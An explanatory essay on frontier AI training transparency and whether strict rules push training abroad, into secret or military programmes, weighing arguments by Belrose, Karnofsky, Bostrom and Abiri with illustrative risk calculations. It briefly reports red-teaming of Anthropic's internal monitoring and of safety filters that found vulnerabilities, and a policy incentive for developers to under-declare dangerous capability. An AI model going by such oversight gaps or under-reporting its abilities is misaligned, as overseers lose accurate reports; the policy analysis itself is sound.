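# Transparency of AI training, and whether regulation drives it out of sight

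## How frontier AI is trained and who can see it

Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which takes a very large amount of computing power. A few companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Their models write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without help.

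Governments have begun to regulate frontier AI development, and people who worry about the risks of AI disagree about how they should do it. Some fear that strict rules on training would push it into other countries, closed company teams, military programmes or secret projects, where fewer cautious researchers take part and outsiders see less. Others think this threat is overstated. A third group would start with rules that require companies to disclose how they train models but don't restrict the training. Much of the disagreement is about visibility, meaning how much people outside the developing team can learn about a training run and the resulting model, and how soon. Estimating how much visibility a rule would destroy requires knowing how much exists now, which varies a good deal between stages of development.

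### From chips to release

To train a frontier model, a developer first buys or rents thousands of specialised processors and houses them in a data centre with enough electricity to run them together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, gives a formula for estimating power draw in its methods notes, *Estimation*. By that formula, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips with their servers and cooling draw about 138 megawatts.

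The next stage is pretraining. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input text into a prediction of what follows. Engineers feed it text in tokens (words or pieces of words), compare each prediction with the actual next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives unusually full figures. The larger of its two models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means roughly 350,000 or more rounds of adjustment. The error kept spiking during training, and the spikes returned even after the engineers went back to an earlier saved state. The engineers eventually found two fixes that work, but they do not yet fully understand why. Outsiders depend on the developer to publish such problems, which the team sees as they happen.

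A pretrained model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic scorer grades the attempts, and further training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. DeepSeek says on its model card that it used a two-step process. It first trained specialist models for different domains, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, and then merged them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of others.

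Throughout this process, the developer's staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities such as skill at cyberattacks, and try to break its safeguards, which the industry calls red-teaming.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the public can also use it. Staff may have the model write code, generate training data or run experiments for the next model. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the internal version often has fewer safeguards than the public one and more permissions, sometimes including permission to launch training runs. They use the term only for models that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include any model that does sensitive work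 inside the developer, even one already on sale. The wider definition suits the question of visibility better, because a model's customers learn very little about how its developer uses it internally.

At the release stage, the developer offers the model to outside users, either through a service it controls or as open weights, which are parameters that anyone can download. Some models are never released, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) allows for this case. One interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep the big base model to themselves and sell cheaper models distilled from it.

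### Counting compute

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, warn against confusing this total with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, an older chip with a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

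Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a rule of thumb: six operations per parameter per training token. Epoch AI explains where the six comes from. Making a prediction (the forward pass) takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how each parameter should change (the backward pass) takes about twice as much again, so four. There is one trap. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, and then only the active parameters count. V4-Pro activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion, so its pretraining took roughly

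6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Putting in all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26, more than thirty times too much. For a sense of scale, ten thousand A100s at 40 percent of their top speed, which is typical of large runs, would need about thirteen weeks. (That is an illustration and says nothing about the chips DeepSeek used.)

Lawmakers like to use training compute because it is available early. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10^26. Heim and Koessler argue for thresholds on the grounds that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists or count its users until after release. They defend thresholds only as a first filter, since compute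 is a crude proxy for what a model can do and a cruder one for harm.

The V4-Pro estimate covers only pretraining and falls 3 percent short of the European threshold, so whether the model crosses it could depend on the counting rules. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) also count later training and the generation of private synthetic data, but not the compute spent on training the "parent" models in a distillation. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent to it and, in the largest case they knew of (a small robotics model aside), about 14 percent. An extra 1 percent would leave V4-Pro under the threshold, and an extra 14 percent would put it over. DeepSeek's specialist models also look a lot like distillation parents, in which case much of the reinforcement learning might not count. The Commission also accepts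 estimates with an error of up to 30 percent and can designate a model that falls below the threshold, so an outsider could not settle the model's legal position from the published figures alone.

### Who learns what

The table shows who can usually see what about the training of a closed commercial model. Contracts and local law can increase that access, and a developer that chooses to publish can increase it a great deal.

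| Stage | The team | Other staff | Outside evaluators | Governments | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centre | Type, number and schedule of chips | The rough scale | Little | Permits and power contracts; a cloud provider's records where law gives access | The building, plus announcements and press reports |
| Pretraining | Everything, as it happens | Often that a run is under way | Usually nothing | A compute estimate, where a disclosure duty applies | Usually nothing at the time |
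| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, scoring and results | Early versions, if they have access | Usually nothing | Little beyond the compute estimate | A short description later, if any |
| Internal testing | Full results | Selected results | Whatever access the developer grants | Results of tests by government institutes, by agreement | A summary at release |
| Internal deployment | Uses, logs and failures | Their own use of the model | Rare access, by agreement | Periodic summaries and incident reports, where law requires them | What the developer chooses to state |
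| Release | Everything | The product and its documents | The product, sometimes with extra access | The product and any legal filings | The model's behaviour; its parameters if the weights are open |

The column on other staff is the least reliable, because companies seldom say how many employees can use an unreleased model or how senior they must be. Charnock and colleagues include these details among the facts they want developers to disclose.

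Outside evaluators base most of their assessments on public information and public products, according to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*. When a developer grants more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence the timing and scope of the evaluation and what the evaluators publish. Deeper access has sometimes been useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of the filters that screen their models' inputs and outputs, and the testers found weaknesses that the companies then fixed. But as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access, meaning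 direct inspection of a model's parameters and inner workings, on a closed model, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

Governments lose the most visibility when developers deploy AI systems internally. After a public release, users, academics, journalists and competitors reveal information about a system whether or not the developer likes it. Internal use produces no such information, and Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. They contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data.

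The uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimates of training compute gives a fair idea of how much the public doesn't know. When a developer reports the details, Epoch AI considers its estimate accurate to within a factor of 3. The range widens to a factor of 31 in either direction when analysts have to guess the hardware and training time, as with GPT-4, one of the best-known models in the world.

### Three kinds of rule

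A training rule, such as a pause, a cap or a licence, limits the training of a model or sets conditions on it. To have any effect, it must apply before or during the big pretraining run, when officials can rely only on plans for chips and spending and on forecasts of compute.

A release rule applies when the developer offers the model to outside users, at which point officials have a finished model to test. But a developer can use the model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The boundary is slightly less clear in Europe, where, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others.

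A disclosure duty requires developers to report facts about training, models or incidents, but not to ask permission. Lawmakers can attach one to any stage. Under the AI Act, for instance, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be well before training ends. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues had already distinguished reporting from licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They proposed reporting requirements to help regulators see how development was proceeding, and discussed licences for deployment and "potentially" for development itself.

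Actual laws mix the three, and a training rule nearly always includes a disclosure duty, because officials must know about a training run to license it. Officials therefore learn more about the developers who apply for a licence. The effect of licensing on overall visibility depends on the displaced share, which is the fraction of regulated work that moves out of the rule's reach instead of complying or stopping.

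### Four ways out of view

Displacement occurs when a rule causes an activity to move to a place, or take a form, that the rule does not cover. It is called regulatory flight when the activity moves to a jurisdiction with looser rules. For example, a company might train its next model in a foreign data centre, or move its research team abroad as well.

A developer can also make its work less visible without moving its chips, by keeping a model for internal use, telling fewer of its staff and publishing less. This can happen without any pressure from a regulator. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20 percent expected public release. The reasons participants gave included the head start such a model would give its owner's own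 research. It will therefore be hard to tell whether a rule made a company more secretive or whether this would have happened anyway.

A state or military programme is a third route, and it would affect the groups in the table differently. Some officials would see more than they do today, perhaps everything, while outside evaluators without clearance and the public would see almost nothing.

Finally, developers can stay below a compute threshold by training a smaller model or arranging the work so that less of it counts. Heim and Koessler think the threshold is hard to evade because less compute generally means a less capable model, though they grant that better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which could make that threshold difficult to operate.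 If regulators respond by raising it, they will lose sight of some models even though the developers changed nothing.

A developer can move a training run abroad and still disclose its details, or make it secret without moving it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published V4-Pro's parameter count, its token count and an account of what went wrong in training. OpenAI, an American company, did not disclose the compute used to train GPT-4, so Epoch AI estimated it from second-hand reports. DeepSeek was not trying to escape regulation, so these examples are not evidence that regulation drives training abroad, but they do show that a developer's country is a poor guide to how much outsiders will learn.

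## The argument that strict rules push training out of sight

A model trained abroad need not be a secret one, but people who worry about strict rules expect distance and secrecy to go together. Some of them are very worried about advanced AI, and at least one would pause its development everywhere if he could. What they object to is a rule that covers only part of the world's frontier training. In steps, the argument runs:

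1. A rule on training binds some developers and not others.
2. Frontier training is so valuable that someone will continue it wherever the rule does not apply.
3. The people who continue are, on average, less careful than the people who obey.
4. Outsiders see less of their work, so mistakes and dangerous abilities more often go unnoticed.
5. Total risk can therefore rise, even though the developers who obey become safer.

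The conclusion is only that a strict rule *can* raise risk. The rule also does some good, and the premises don't show which effect is larger. That depends on how much of the work escapes the rule and how much more dangerous that work becomes.

### A pause that only some countries join

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a detailed version of this case in a 2023 essay against pausing AI development, written when GPT-4 was the leading model. She first argues that no realistic pause would be global, because any country could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, by refusing to sign a treaty or by signing and continuing development in secret. She also doubts that pessimists could persuade every government that alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) is as hard as they think. She therefore supposes that some Western countries pause while the rest continue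 slightly more slowly.

She then predicts that illegal labs inside the pausing countries would rent training hardware in other countries and operate it remotely, so an inspector looking for large data centres at home would find nothing. The least cautious researchers would join labs based in countries without a pause, and might not have to move because they could work remotely. Legal labs would look for gaps in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building one with fewer parameters than GPT-4 that uses them more efficiently. Governments outside the pause would try to attract AI investment in the hope of getting ahead.

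Belrose expects enforcement to get harder each year because hardware keeps getting cheaper. She uses a historical trend of computing power per dollar doubling every two and a half years. At that rate, a training run that costs $160 million when a pause begins would cost $10 million ten years later, and far more groups could afford to do it quietly.

These are predictions, and Belrose grants that some of them are probably wrong. She does not point to any AI lab or researcher that had already moved because of a rule. The loophole she describes is also partly due to bad drafting. A limit on parameters would miss a smaller model trained on more text, but a compute threshold would not, since halving the parameters and doubling the tokens leaves total compute unchanged. A compute threshold would still miss models that use better algorithms to achieve the same capability with less compute.

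Belrose's argument against a pause depends as much on her view of its benefits as on her view of evasion. She thought that alignment research was going well and depended on access to the newest models, so a pause would damage lawful safety work too. On that view, a pause has almost no benefits to offset the harm of displacing training. Someone who expects a pause to make compliant developers much safer could accept all her predictions about illegal labs and still want the pause.

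### Rules that work as an honour system

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was much more sympathetic to pausing. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something similarly bad, at between 10 and 90 percent if AI capable of this arrived soon. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause covering larger models, the hardware to train them and the algorithms behind them. But he feared that campaigning for this might produce a "partial pause" instead, and he was unsure whether that would be good.

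In one version, some countries pause and many researchers go elsewhere. In another, governments ban large training runs but don't restrict chips, algorithms or later improvements to existing models, so progress is extraordinarily fast when the ban ends. His most original worry is that a law could have so many loopholes, or be so badly designed, that it works as an honour system. The people most concerned about the risks would drop out of AI development, while the less concerned moved ahead quickly. Protective measures would then fall even further behind capabilities.

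Strict rules can leave the work to less cautious developers even if nobody emigrates or breaks the law. A cautious developer respects the rule's purpose and stops, while a less cautious one finds a reading of the text that allows it to continue. Karnofsky expects the most careful people to leave the work, whereas Belrose expects the least careful to leave the regulated countries. Both could happen together, but the harms differ. The researchers Belrose describes were already careless, and moving makes them harder to observe. In Karnofsky's case, the work may stay visible but loses the people most likely to object to it, which matters only if they were influencing how it was done.

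Karnofsky nevertheless thought a partial pause would probably be good if it took the form of an American law, with broad public support, against training runs above a threshold set near the most capable models of the day. He would have welcomed such a law even with weak enforcement at home, no progress yet on enforcement abroad and no limits on hardware or algorithms, because it would signal to other countries how serious the danger was. He thought an executive order would be a bad idea if enforcement was patchy and the next administration would probably cancel it. He held both opinions with little confidence.

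Karnofsky and Belrose disagree about how foreign governments would react. Karnofsky hopes a serious American law would encourage them to act too, which would leave fewer developers outside the rules over time. Belrose expects them to see an opportunity and invest. Neither offers much evidence, and Britain and China, for example, could easily react differently.

A year later, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky extended the worry beyond pauses. He thought that any set of precautions would be extremely hard to enforce completely, and that incomplete enforcement could handicap responsible developers in a global race. He called this a problem for most ways of reducing AI risk, other than racing forward and hoping. He suggested that voluntary commitments include escape clauses, which would let a company stop complying if a rival without such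 a commitment was close to building a more capable model. Readers were still arguing about that passage in the comments on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), after he had led a rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy.

The rewrite dropped what many people had taken to be a promise to pause, alone if necessary, when safeguards fell short. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This is the most extreme form of the argument about partial rules, because the rule binds only one company. Anthropic stood to gain by accepting the argument. (Karnofsky had disclosed in 2023 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI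 through her.) That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, but it is a stronger case against a lone promise than against a law, because a law that bound all of a country's developers would leave far fewer rivals free to set the pace.

Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to its rivals. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company said its old policy had rewarded it for not declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, because the declaration would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Outsiders could then get a misleading picture of the risk. A law that imposed heavy duties above some level of capability and left the measuring to the developer could create the same incentive, and information would then be lost even if no work moved elsewhere.

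### Flight from milder rules

Supporters of regulation worry about displacement too. Anderljung and colleagues propose standards, reporting and possible licences, but accept that these could backfire if they gave companies a reason to move to places with less onerous rules. They ask how governments can avoid this "regulatory flight". They evidently think that rules milder than a pause can also cause displacement.

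The most promising answer to this argument is to apply the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever the company trains it. Users are unlikely to move to another jurisdiction to use a different model, and companies want to sell to them. To keep their customers in California or Europe, firms in other industries have followed the rules there and applied them well beyond those places.

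The threat of blocking sales works best for models that a company intends to sell. A government can't use it against a model that the developer uses only internally, because that model has no customers. The developer could train such a model abroad, use it to speed up its research, and sell a different model in the regulated market. A government could respond by making sales conditional on how a company conducts all its training, but it would then have to find out about foreign training runs that the company had strong reasons to hide.

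The amount of frontier training a country hosts also matters. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that overly strict and broad British rules might deny people the benefits of AI without reducing global risk much, though it still favours tailored obligations for frontier developers. Rules in a country that hosts very little frontier training can't displace much of it, and are more likely to fail by changing almost nothing.

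### Covert and military programmes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. He asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, if it might greatly extend their lives or kill them. He would move quickly towards the necessary capability and then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers have the real system to study.

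Three of the fourteen dangers are forms of displacement. AI work may continue underground, or with less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Countries may sign an international agreement and then cheat through covert programmes. A pause may also exempt national security, which would push AI work from the civilian sector into the military.

The government writes the military exemption into the law, so a military programme doesn't have to find a loophole or move abroad. Bostrom thinks the exemption could lead to more focus on destructive uses, less transparency and democratic oversight, a greater danger of coups or concentrated power, and perhaps less competent work on alignment. The officials with access might provide some oversight if they were competent and answerable to someone. But a military programme would also have the money and chips that an illegal lab would struggle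 to find.

Bostrom calls these dangers "quite plausible" but does not estimate how likely they are. He thinks the risks depend on the kind of pause. He sees less risk of most of these side effects if the leading developer slows down by itself while it is still ahead. That pause would end when a rival caught up, and he thinks any lead is now only a few months. A moratorium by one government adds the danger of militarisation. An international ban with effective verification might avoid that, but one without tight enforcement would leave AI development to the least cooperative states and to cheats. He also describes a smaller bargain, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

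On this account, displacement is as much a reason to make a rule wider and easier to verify as it is a reason to have no rule. Bostrom warns that enforcement tight enough to stop displacement everywhere might make a temporary pause permanent, and that the enforcement system could itself become oppressive.

### Which premises need a pause

Some of the objections above apply only to rules that stop training. If nobody may train a larger model, safety researchers are left with old models, and improvements in chips and algorithms accumulate until the ban ends. A reporting duty has neither effect, and a licensing requirement has them only if officials refuse or delay so many applications that it works like a pause.

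The premise that a rule binds some developers and not others holds for almost any rule, since most have a border, a threshold or an exemption. But the premise that valuable work will continue leads to a different result under a milder rule. Under a pause, a developer that wants to keep training has to move, hide or find a loophole, while under a disclosure duty it can also comply and keep training. The more valuable the work, the smaller the burden of paperwork is by comparison, so the value that leads developers to evade a pause also gives them a reason to accept a light disclosure duty.

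A disclosure duty doesn't force careful developers to drop out either, so it removes most of Karnofsky's honour-system problem. The developers with the most to hide may still leave, so the worry about lost visibility applies to them, but outsiders learn more about everyone else.

Companies sometimes apply the argument even to very light rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI as warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight and that even modest compliance requirements could harm national security. The paper disputes the warning, and other critics also think developers are unlikely to leave. OpenAI would bear the cost of the rules in question, so it has reason to exaggerate how readily developers would move.

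The argument also appears in debates about access to finished models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access pushes use of the models beyond oversight, and that governments can monitor more of it by offering an alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Some people would still go elsewhere to avoid being watched. The equivalent for training might be to give licensed developers cheap access to computing power. That would make compliance more attractive, but it would also subsidise the activity the rule was meant to restrain.

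### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much training a rule can push out of sight before it does more harm than good.

Let each unit of frontier training carry a risk of 1 when there is no rule. A unit could be a certain amount of compute, and the scale is arbitrary because only the ratios matter. Suppose that work under a strict rule carries a risk of 0.6 per unit, because developers take precautions they would otherwise have skipped. Displaced work carries a risk of 2, because the people doing it are less careful and fewer outsiders catch their mistakes. If *d* is the displaced share and all the other work complies, the total is

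0.6 × (1 − *d*) + 2 × *d* = 0.6 + 1.4*d*.

The rule lowers total risk as long as this is below 1, which means

*d* < (1 − 0.6) / (2 − 0.6) ≈ 29%.

The fraction is the gain from a unit of work that complies, divided by the extra risk when a unit escapes the rules instead of complying.

Suppose a mild disclosure duty lowers the risk of complying work only to 0.85. The limit is then (1 − 0.85) / (2 − 0.85), or about 13 percent. A mild rule gives developers less reason to leave, but it also does less good, so less displacement is enough to cancel its benefit.

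A strict rule may also stop some work altogether. If 20 percent stops and carries no further risk, the total is 0.6 × (0.8 − *d*) + 2*d*, and the limit rises to about 37 percent of the original work. This assumes that stopping has no downside, but Bostrom would object that stopping also prolongs exposure to other dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced.

The results depend heavily on how dangerous displaced work is:

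| Risk per unit of displaced work | Limit for the strict rule | Limit for the strict rule if 20% of work stops | Limit for the disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 44% | 58% | 23% |
| 2 | 29% | 37% | 13% |
| 3 | 17% | 22% | 7% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% | 4% |

Nobody knows the true values. The displaced share is probably the easiest to estimate once a rule is in force, since researchers can at least count the companies and data centres that move openly, though they can't count secret projects the same way. The figure for complying work depends on whether the required precautions reduce risk. If they don't, even slight displacement makes the rule harmful.

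The figure for displaced work is the hardest to estimate, because it describes the work that outsiders see least. If it is below 1, no amount of displacement can make the rule backfire. Some supporters of restriction think it is, arguing that researchers who can't publish, raise money or sell anything will make slow progress. This is plausible for a small illegal group but much less so for a military programme or a rival country's leading company. Foreign governments could also add work of their own, as Belrose expects. If every displaced unit led to one and a half units abroad, the effect would be the same as raising the figure from 2 to 3, and the strict rule's limit would fall to 17 percent.

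The limit also depends on who leaves and who stops. Suppose, as Belrose predicts, that the least careful people leave, and that their work already carried a risk of 1.6. Much of the danger then existed before the rule, so if the rule cuts everyone else's risk by 40 percent, its limit is about 38 percent instead of 29. Karnofsky's honour system lowers the limit. If the 20 percent who stop are careful developers whose work carried a risk of only 0.5, the world loses its safest work, and the limit is about 33 percent instead of 37.

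Frontier training is also concentrated in a few companies, so each departure would displace a large share of it. With five developers of equal size, one departure would displace 20 percent. On the original numbers, the strict rule would still lower total risk if one developer left but would raise it if two did. The disclosure duty would raise total risk if even one left, although developers would have much less reason to leave.

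## The argument that the threat of flight is overstated

There are so few frontier developers that a single departure could undo much of the good a strict rule does, but supporters of binding rules argue that departures would be rare. A developer that left would risk its biggest markets and would have to find chips, electricity and staff elsewhere. Supporters therefore see talk of leaving mainly as a way to win softer rules. They also doubt the present situation is worth protecting, since companies already race each other and keep much of their work secret.

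*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, sets out much of this case. He rejects what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He argues that this belief depends on three false assumptions: that a lead gained by deregulating lasts, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first helps national security more than skipping safeguards harms it.

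### The price of leaving a market

A company that trains its models abroad still wants to sell them in rich countries, and those countries can set conditions. The spread of EU rules beyond the EU is known as the Brussels effect. It is *de facto* when companies change what they sell in other countries, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, had both effects. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Siegmann and Anderljung, argued while the EU's AI Act was still a draft that both effects were likely for parts of the EU's AI rules, and that Europe would probably have more influence than the United States or China.

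Parts of a European regulation spread to other markets when one version of a product is cheaper to make than two. A developer can easily give Europeans a different content filter, but repeating a pretraining run for them would be expensive. If Europe sets conditions on how that run is done, the developer will probably either meet them for the model it sells everywhere or keep the model out of Europe.

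A developer that makes a quarter of its profit in Europe should be willing to stay there if complying with European rules costs less than that profit. Testing and paperwork would probably cost much less. A ban on training its next model might cost more, because the developer could lose customers all over the world to rivals that kept training.

Abiri offers a good deal of evidence that regulation costs less than companies claim. Firms in a British scheme for testing financial products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more funding. The median American review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples are weaker support than Abiri suggests. Firms had to apply to the British scheme, so it may have attracted the stronger ones, and even a quick drug review adds delay. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be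 expensive, citing an American banking law that added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs. His evidence makes it plausible that oversight can be inexpensive, but it is of little use for estimating the cost of a cap or a pause.

Developers can also avoid a rule without losing customers if lawmakers tie it to where a model is trained instead of where it is sold. In a consultation on copyright and AI, the UK government said that leading developers train their models in countries with clearer or more permissive copyright rules instead of in Britain. Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so these developers have no duty under British law to the owners of the works they copy. The government was arguing for a change in the law, however, and electricity prices or existing data centres might explain some of the decisions to train elsewhere.

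Rules tied to market access do little to constrain a developer that never sells its model, though such a developer needs chips as much as any other.

### Chips, power and people

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that frontier training is unusually easy to regulate because it is so big. He thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP was possible by 2030. It would need tens of millions of chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100 and about 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people uses. No start-up or academic group could raise the hundreds of billions of dollars required, so a regulator would have to watch only perhaps five to ten companies.

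The supply chain is narrower still, with only one to three companies at many steps in making advanced AI chips, according to Belfield. By comparison, the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of countries that restricts nuclear exports, each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Skilled people are also scarce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research that pushes AI towards superintelligence.

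Workers with AI skills can move much more easily than a data centre. Abiri cites a finding that a third of those with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year. Most presumably stayed in the same country, but a developer trying to assemble a team abroad would find plenty of people used to changing jobs.

Concentration also protects only the newest models. Abiri reports that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, fell from $4.6 million to $450,000 in two years. On a public leaderboard where users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. He argues from these figures that no country can keep a lead for long, so a lead isn't worth sacrificing safety for.

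The same figures are a problem for a country considering restrictions on its own developers. If foreign rivals are only months behind, the work can continue elsewhere even if no developer leaves. Supporters of regulation can fairly say that a leading developer would need a long time to relocate and that rivals could catch up quickly. Together, these claims imply that a national rule controls the frontier only for a limited time.

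### What companies gain from the threat

OpenAI's warning about "regulatory arbitrage" is narrower than the one Abiri disputes. In a submission on the US government's AI plans, OpenAI (2025) said that China could benefit from regulatory arbitrage created by American states, because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. It also warned about "burdensome" requirements, whereas Abiri describes it as objecting to modest ones. OpenAI's concern is that regulated companies could lose ground to rivals even if no company moves, so evidence that American developers won't emigrate does not answer it.

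In Britain, OpenAI came closer to warning of flight. Its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), quoted by Abiri, said that developers choose where to train based partly on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance".

A company that intends to stay can still gain by threatening to leave, because the threat is easy to make and lawmakers who believe it may weaken the rule. In its American submission, OpenAI asked for protection from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic, in a submission that Abiri also quotes, warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas if the country did not meet their energy needs. That warning had nothing to do with safety rules, which suggests that companies find relocation a convenient argument for whatever they want.

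This is a good reason to discount the threats, but it doesn't show that developers would stay. What they did after earlier threats is better evidence of that. Public threats are also poor evidence about secret work, because a developer that planned to hide a training run would be unlikely to announce it.

Abiri corrects the claim, which companies sometimes add, that Chinese developers work without constraint. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, and its security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by about six months. But regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, and the rules apply only to products for the public, according to a Reuters headline that Abiri cites. The rules would have delayed a developer's launch in China, but they would not have restrained a training run or a model that the developer kept to itself.

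### The work that rules would displace

Supporters of binding rules also argue that pushing some work elsewhere may not make it much more dangerous if developers already race, skip precautions and tell outsiders little. In the break-even calculation, if displaced work is twice as risky as it would be without the rule, the strict rule stops reducing total risk once 29 percent of the work moves. If displaced work is only 1.2 times as risky, that limit rises to 67 percent.

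Abiri gives examples of how poorly companies have protected their technology without such rules. An intruder stole details of OpenAI's AI designs in 2023. That same year, the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online, and developers quickly built their own versions. A company that keeps its technology secret from regulators can therefore still have it stolen.

AI training may also become harder to monitor even if governments don't regulate it. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities run by states probably don't exist yet, but could appear as governments recognise what is at stake. Chips are also spreading, which makes them harder to track. If Scher and colleagues are right, governments that delay regulation to avoid driving AI work into secrecy may later find that some of it has become secret anyway.

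Although transparency is already poor, some alternatives are worse than others. A commercial developer has customers who notice faults, employees who talk to journalists and, in some cases, agreements with government testers. A covert military programme could lack all of these. The argument is therefore strongest if training is likely to move to another commercial company, and weakest if it is likely to move to a state programme.

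### When weak rules lower safety

Fear of flight can push lawmakers towards light rules, or towards rules on the businesses that use AI instead of the companies that train it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a game-theoretic model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* to show how such rules can make AI less safe.

In their model, a regulator first announces minimum levels of safety. A general-purpose developer then decides how much to invest in an AI model's performance and safety. A specialist, such as a firm adapting the AI model for hospitals, sees the result, adds its own investment and sells the product. Either firm can drop out. If *r* is revenue, δ the developer's share, and *c*_G and *c*_D the two firms' costs, the developer's profit is δ*r* − *c*_G and the specialist's is (1 − δ)*r* − *c*_D.

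Suppose the rule applies only to the specialist, and requires slightly less safety than the product would have had without it. The developer knows that the specialist must now bring the product up to the minimum, however unsafe it is at first, so the developer can spend less on safety and leave the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist stops at the minimum, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been with no rule.

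A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. It leaves out performance and assumes that each unit of safety adds 8 to revenue, which the two firms split equally. Adding *x* units costs a firm *x*². Without a rule, each firm adds 2 units, because any further safety would cost it more than the 4 per unit it earns.

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
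|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialist must reach 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Developer must reach 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Developer must reach 4 and specialist 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

In the last row, both firms earn more than they did without a rule, even though the rule only removed options. Each firm's spending on safety also raises the other's revenue, but a firm acting alone ignores that and spends too little. A rule that binds both firms lets the developer invest more without worrying that the specialist will take advantage by investing less.

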